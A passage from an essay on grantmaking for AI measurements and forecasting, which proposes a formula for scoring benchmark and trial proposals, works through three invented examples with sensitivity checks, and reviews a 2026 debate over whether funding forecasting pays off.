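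None of the five conditions concerns who will use the result. Open Philanthropy was aware of this problem. Its suggested research topics included how anyone can be confident that a high score justifies meaningful action on safety, and how to publish results without turning dangerous capabilities into targets. But applicants with a new benchmark didn't have to solve these problems for their own test.

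The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems cooperate. Its *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* require applicants to justify their metrics, explain why they need a new benchmark instead of an improved old one, and say why they don't expect AI progress to saturate the new one quickly. The answers help a funder judge whether someone else would supply the result and how long it would stay useful. The guidelines don't cover acceleration or who would use the result.

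In its 2026 call for proposals, which offered up to $5 million or more, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences asked for evaluations whose validity is "decision-relevant". It warned that a benchmark without a credible argument for its validity would be uncompetitive. One such argument is that scores would stay meaningful even if developers optimized for them. Applicants also had to state what the funder would learn if the project failed.

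Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, ran a call for proposals on AI forecasting tools that closed in February 2026. It judged proposals partly on their likely effect on high-stakes decisions. It also gave credit for evidence that decision-makers wanted the project, though an applicant could succeed without that evidence. It considered whether the grants might speed up AI and judged their net effect more likely to be positive, partly because the sums were modest, but it didn't estimate the size of any speedup.

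Funders of social-policy research ask more directly how findings will be used. Arnold Ventures' *Strengthening Evidence* (2026), a call for randomized trials in the United States, says that a strong application names the decision-makers who would benefit and explains how a finding could change policy, such as through a budget allocation or a new rule. The British government's Evaluation Task Force requires nearly all projects in its *Evaluation Accelerator Fund Phase 5* (2026) to have findings to share by March 2027, and it gives a better score to applications with a letter of support from frontline decision-makers.

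The British reviewers give 40% of the marks to the strategic case, 40% to the methods and delivery, and 20% to the finances. For an AI measurement, a funder should multiply the scores for the parts instead of adding them. If nobody will act on a result, its decision value is zero however good the methods are, but with added marks a proposal with excellent methods, a sensible budget and no user could still score 60%.

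### From a named decision to a score

Some of Open Philanthropy's staff already multiply. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, describes a simple version of their method: take the benefits per year, multiply by the number of years and the chance of success, and divide by the cost. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its methods are most developed for global health. For an AI measurement, it helps to split the chance of success into three parts:

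score = *T* × *N* × *A* × *V* − *S* − *K*

- *T* is the chance that the result arrives in time for the decision.
- *N* is the chance that nobody else would supply an equally useful result by then.
- *A* is the chance that the decision-maker follows the result.
- *V* is the expected value of the result to a decision-maker who receives it in time and follows it.
- *S* is the expected cost of the steering effect.
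- *K* is the cost of the measurement.

*V* is the expected value of sample information from decision theory, so a funder can estimate it with the methods that health economists use. *V*, *S* and *K* must be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

To fill in the formula, a funder can take these steps:

1. Write down the decision, who will make it and when.
2. State the result that would change it. If neither the applicant nor the decision-maker can name one, stop here.
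3. Ask the decision-maker and some independent forecasters how likely each possible result is, and what they would believe and do after each one. This has to include the disappointing results, which METR left out of its pilot on automated research.
4. Calculate *V* from the answers.
5. Estimate the three chances, preferably with help from people who won't receive the grant.
6. Subtract the steering effect and the cost.

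Naming the decision date makes *N* much easier to estimate. Hickman assumes by default that a grant brings a benefit forward by five years, or less in a field where many other people are active. Five years would be far too long for most AI tests, and the right figure is hard to estimate. But if a company will decide in January 2028, the funder only has to guess whether someone else will produce the result before then.

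*V* already includes the chance that the result will call for a change, so *A* must not count it again. Each chance should also assume that the earlier conditions hold. For example, *A* is the chance that the decision-maker follows a result that arrived in time and that nobody else supplied. An official may be less willing to act on a single, unconfirmed study, so *A* could be lower when *N* is high.

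### Three invented proposals

The following examples use invented figures in millions of dollars.

The first proposal is a research test in which AI agents attempt open-ended research projects that take people a month. An AI company's board will decide in January 2028 whether AI-run experiments need human approval. Forecasters think there is a 20% chance that the agents will succeed at half of the projects. If they do, requiring approval would bring a net gain of 500, so *V* is 0.2 × 500 = 100.

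The second is another coding benchmark, with tasks that take a programmer a day. A labour ministry might use it to set its 2028 budget for retraining. The result has a 40% chance of justifying a change worth 50, so *V* is 20.

The third is a laboratory trial that repeats the Active Site study with newer models and more participants. A government will decide in late 2027 whether to tighten the screening of synthetic DNA. The trial has a 10% chance of justifying a change worth 400, so *V* is 40. This is well below the $200 million in the earlier example of a repeated trial, which assumed the precaution would remove the whole risk of an outbreak.

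| | Research test | Coding benchmark | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in time (*T*) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Nobody else supplies it (*N*) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision-maker acts (*A*) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value if acted on (*V*) | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Steering effect (*S*) | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Cost (*K*) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Score | 3 | −2.64 | 3.48 |

The full calculations are:

- Research test: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 − 3 − 3 = 3
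- Coding benchmark: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 − 2 − 1 = −2.64
- Laboratory trial: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 40 − 0.2 − 4 = 3.48

The coding benchmark has an expected benefit of only 0.36, so it would lose money even if it had no steering effect. Many other people build coding benchmarks, and the ministry has little reason to base a budget on one. The benchmark is still the cheapest and the most likely to finish on time, which might make it attractive to a funder who wants visible results.

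The laboratory trial has the highest score, but the research test brings more benefit per million dollars (2.0 after subtracting the steering effect, compared with about 1.9 for the trial). A funder with enough money for both should compare each score with zero. If the budget covers only one, the funder should compare the benefits per dollar, as Hickman's formula does, and slightly prefer the research test.

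The research test's score turns negative if its steering effect costs more than $6 million. At the earlier, very rough price of $1.7 billion per day of acceleration, the assumed cost of $3 million is equivalent to AI arriving about two and a half minutes sooner, and the break-even cost to about five minutes. Nobody can estimate acceleration that precisely. The positive score therefore depends on a judgement that the test would have almost no chance of speeding up AI research, and the funder should say so when recommending the grant.

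### Which rankings survive

Suppose the expected benefit of each proposal (*T* × *N* × *A* × *V*) could be half, equal to, or double the estimate, and the steering effect could be a third of, equal to, or three times the estimate. Each proposal then has nine possible combinations.

| | Lowest score | Highest score | Combinations above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research test | −7.50 | 14.00 | 6 of 9 |
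| Coding benchmark | −6.82 | −0.95 | 0 of 9 |
| Laboratory trial | −0.76 | 11.29 | 6 of 9 |

The coding benchmark scores below zero in every combination, so the funder can reject it without better estimates. The trial also scores higher than the benchmark in all 81 possible pairings. But it scores higher than the research test in only 45, which is barely better than a coin toss, so the funder shouldn't treat 3.48 as meaningfully higher than 3.

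The two proposals differ much more in their worst outcomes. The trial's lowest score is −0.76, because its steering effect is small and the funder can lose little more than the trial's cost. The research test could do harm worth more than twice its cost. A cautious funder might therefore prefer the trial, or look for a way to make the research test safer.

Varying one input at a time would make both proposals look more robust than they are. Open Philanthropy's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) includes an estimate for a grant on detecting lead in paint. The estimated benefit was about 6,500 times the cost. Setting any one input to its most pessimistic value left the return above the threshold of slightly over 2,000 times the cost, but doing so for all the inputs with a stated range at once would reduce it to about 530 times. That combination is unlikely,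 but someone who is too optimistic about one input may well be too optimistic about the others.

The three chances in the score have the same problem. Few people could tell a 30% chance that a board will act from a 24% chance, but if the true figures for the research test were each a fifth lower (0.4, 0.48 and 0.24), its expected benefit would fall from 9 to 4.6 and its score from 3 to −1.4.

### How design changes the score

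A funder can ask for changes to a proposal before deciding on it. In the research test, the chance that the board acts is the smallest of the three. If the board agreed beforehand to require human approval after a stated result, and this raised the chance from 0.3 to 0.5, the score would rise from 3 to 9. Delaying a grant for a few weeks while the applicant negotiates such an if-then commitment could therefore be worthwhile. The funder should check that the company hasn't asked for an easier test in return.

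Faster delivery that raised the chance of the result arriving before the board's decision from 0.5 to 0.7 would also add 3.6 to the score, so the funder could pay up to that much for extra staff or for a first report on a small number of projects. A preliminary result is less precise, but the board can't use a more precise one that arrives too late.

Many benchmark proposals would probably benefit more from a user who is more likely to act than from harder tasks. Suppose the team behind the coding benchmark replaced its day-long tasks with month-long ones. The result would be harder to find elsewhere (*N* = 0.5) and more valuable (*V* = 60), but it would cost twice as much and be less likely to arrive on time (*T* = 0.7). The score would improve only from −2.64 to −1.9, because the ministry would still have a 10% chance of acting. If the team also found a user with a 30% chance of acting,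 the score would be 2.3.

Keeping results private reduces the steering effect, but it may also reduce the chance of action, since a board might feel less pressure to follow a result that outsiders can't see. If privacy cut the research test's steering effect from 3 to 1, the score would improve as long as the chance that the board acts stayed above about 23%. Privacy makes much less sense for the laboratory trial, where it could reduce the steering effect by at most 0.2. That benefit would disappear if the chance that the government acts fell by just over one percentage point.

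The choice of grantee may matter too. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* criticizes at least two grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for going to professors who develop agents. One gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a project to build a benchmark of software engineering tasks, led by a professor whose stated goal is to build intelligent agents. This doesn't show that the grants sped anything up, and people who build agents may be unusually good at finding tasks that agents can't do. But a team that can use its benchmark to improve its own agents should probably get a higher estimate for *S*, unless the grant rules out that work.

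### Counting wider uses once

A result may also improve many decisions that nobody has listed. A test of AI research could help people choose careers, governments plan and funders divide their budgets. These unlisted decisions are the strongest practical reason to pay for forecasting value, but they also make it easy to count the same benefit twice. If a test changes a forecast, and the forecast leads the board to require human approval, the whole benefit is the gain from requiring approval. Adding a separate amount for the better forecast would count that gain again.

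A safer rule is to count forecasting value only for decisions that *V* leaves out. Suppose other funders will spend 200 on AI safety next year, and the research test would lead them to move 5% of that to projects that achieve 20% more. The gain is 200 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2. The result must also arrive in time and be unavailable elsewhere, so the funder multiplies by the chances of each, 0.5 and 0.6, to get 0.6. The funder should not also multiply by a chance of action, because the 5% already reflects how much the other funders would respond.

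This raises the research test's score to 3.6, slightly above the trial's. The trial would also have wider uses, so the comparison is fair only if the funder looks for such uses in every proposal. Otherwise, the funding will go to the applicants who are best at thinking up uses.

Funders can also double-count when several grants contribute to one decision. If the board will act only after both a convincing test and a campaign by a policy group, each grant seems to produce the entire gain. Hickman suggests dividing the credit in proportion to each funder's share of the cost or, when nobody knows the total cost, making a subjective estimate. In the lead-paint example, Open Philanthropy gave the development of the testing method 10% of the credit for its eventual use, then credited its own grant with 80% of that. Two projects that depend on each other are simpler to score as one proposal with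 one benefit and both costs.

### A check after the grant

A funder can tell whether its scores are good only if it records the inputs before the result arrives. Arnold Ventures requires its researchers to post an analysis plan publicly before a study begins. A funder of AI measurements could similarly save the named decision, the result that would change it, the three chances and everyone's conditional forecasts.

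When the result is in, the funder can ask the same people for new forecasts and compare each person's actual revision with the predicted one. Suppose someone started at 10% and predicted they would move to 30% if the agents succeeded. The agents succeed, and the person moves to 18%. Log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are the best scale for comparing these changes, because the same change in percentage points means more near zero than near 50%. The predicted change was 1.35 and the actual change was 0.68, so this person moved about half as far as they had expected. If that is typical, and other news didn't cause the difference, the funder could halve the predicted revisions in later proposals.

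Open Philanthropy's record suggests that this kind of checking is feasible but easy to neglect. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants, of which 743 had come due and been scored true or false. Another 487 were overdue. The average Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, was 0.217. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts were only somewhat better than chance. Events that staff had considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of them.

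Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes and usually scored their own. Hickman describes a later review of about 1,000 predictions, which found staff fairly well calibrated and slightly optimistic. Events they had expected to happen about 40% of the time happened about 35% of the time.

A funder that checks only whether each measurement changed its decision would learn very slowly whether its estimates are right. The research test has a 9% chance of arriving in time, being the only source and persuading a decision-maker to follow it. If a funder made 30 such grants and the estimates were right, there would be a 6% chance that none of them changed a decision. The funder can learn faster by checking each part of the estimate separately. After ten grants, it should be clear whether about half of the projects given a 50% chance of finishing on time did so.

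Outsiders could do some of the checking. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* proposes asking forecasters, before a grant is made, to predict how evaluators will later judge the project. If the funder then paid an independent evaluator to review a random sample of its grants, the forecasters would have a reason to be honest about all of them, and neither group would have a stake in the applicant's work looking useful.

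### False precision, unforeseen uses and self-promotion

Even with established base rates and known death rates, a funder's estimates can change a lot in about a year. Open Philanthropy estimated that a trial of a cheap drug for tuberculosis had a 40% chance of leading to a successful treatment and would speed up its adoption by one year. Just over a year after making the grant, staff thought better estimates would have been 30% and three years, and that widespread use would take 18 years instead of eight. Putting these changes into the original formula raises the estimated return by about 80%. The changes didn't overturn the decision to fund the trial, but they could have changed its ranking against a grant with a similar estimated return.

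Estimates for AI measurements are even less certain, so a funder should report the sign of each score and any clear differences between scores, but leave out the decimals. Funders should be especially wary of small probabilities. In a discussion of forecasting grants, one participant objected to arguments that multiply a small chance by a big number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. The research test is such an argument. Splitting the 9% into three larger chances makes the estimate easier to check, but doesn't make it accurate.

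The score also favours uses that someone can foresee. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for AI benchmarks cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as evidence that arguing over existing results rarely led to agreement. An assessor in 2022 would probably not have listed a funder's benchmark programme among the decisions the tournament would inform.

A funder could allow for unforeseen uses by adding the same small amount to every score. Adding 1 would still leave the coding benchmark at −1.64. A larger allowance for a particular proposal needs a reason, such as data that many people could reuse. It should also include an allowance for unforeseen harm, because developers as well as officials may find unexpected uses for the test.

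The most serious practical weakness may be that applicants supply much of the information. Any experienced applicant can name a ministry and describe how the result would inform it. A letter of support is better, but signing one takes an official almost no effort. The funder should therefore ask the official the questions in step 3 without the applicant present.

Money is a stronger signal. In a comment on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, one participant favours encouraging forecasting organizations to earn revenue, as a sign that they provide value. The British evaluation fund gives higher scores to projects with matched funding or staff. But willingness to pay is a poor guide when most of the benefit goes to the public. An AI company might pay well for a test that makes its model look safe and nothing for one that could delay a release, even though the public might gain much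 more from the second.

### The dispute over funding forecasting

In 2026 these problems came up in a public argument about whether philanthropists should fund forecasting at all. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimated that funders associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good) had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The author could point to lives saved by malaria charities and hens released from cages, but not to decisions that forecasts had demonstrably improved. The author thought people had started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve.

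The post also responded to the defence that a few great successes can justify many failures. That approach, called hits-based giving, requires a funder to stop when the successes don't come. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, written by someone who had worked on such projects, makes the related complaint that even organizations that champion forecasting often ignore it in their own decisions and grants.

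The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed some very important decisions, but that many of the details had to stay confidential. He argued that it was better to compare this work with other public-good research, such as the statistics site Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread so widely that they are hard to attribute. He thought it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of the money going into AI policy on finding out which views of AI are right. He agreed that saying a forecast had informed a policy was not enough, and said that the institute shows its confidential cases to its funders so that they can judge them.

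One of his public examples was the tournament's influence on Open Philanthropy's benchmark call. The example passes the first two tests of influence because the tournament came first and the call cites it. It is less certain to pass the third, because by 2023 researchers on all sides increasingly agreed that existing benchmarks were inadequate.

The critic suggested estimating how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely the forecasting work had made it. If the tournament raised the probability of the call by 10 percentage points, and the call's $25 million in grants achieved 20% more than the next-best use of the money, the tournament deserves credit for $25 million × 0.1 × 0.2, or $0.5 million. Both percentages are invented, but they show how a study can influence a large decision and still deserve only modest credit.

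This kind of calculation can help resolve the dispute. A funder can take the few best-documented cases, including confidential ones, and add up their estimated value. If that total covers the cost of the work, the funder doesn't need to measure the diffuse benefits. If it falls far short, the diffuse benefits have to justify almost all of the spending, and the funder should ask for much better evidence of them. Citations are weak evidence for this purpose because officials often cite research to support decisions they have already made.

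The amount of evidence a project needs should also depend on how much time and money it takes. In a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the organizer of a yearly survey of AI forecasts was unsure how much effect the survey had, but decided to repeat it because it seemed at least slightly useful and took only 18 hours to set up. That reasoning is enough for such a small project, but a platform that costs millions of dollars a year needs much stronger evidence that it is useful.

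The critic's argument is stronger against general forecasting platforms than against forecasts collected for a particular decision. Before paying $4 million for the laboratory trial, a funder could spend a small part of that sum on forecasts like those that came too late to help plan the Active Site trial. The funder makes the decision, knows when it will happen, and can act on the forecasts.

Funders seem to be moving towards this narrower use. Coefficient Giving announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, but it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. EA Funds, another grantmaker, still lists forecasting as a field its new Transformative AI Fund will support. Forecasting projects at both funders now compete with other ways of making AI go well. There is still little direct evidence on how much forecasts improve decisions.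 One participant in the dispute, a researcher on a platform for social-science forecasts, was working on a randomized trial to measure this.
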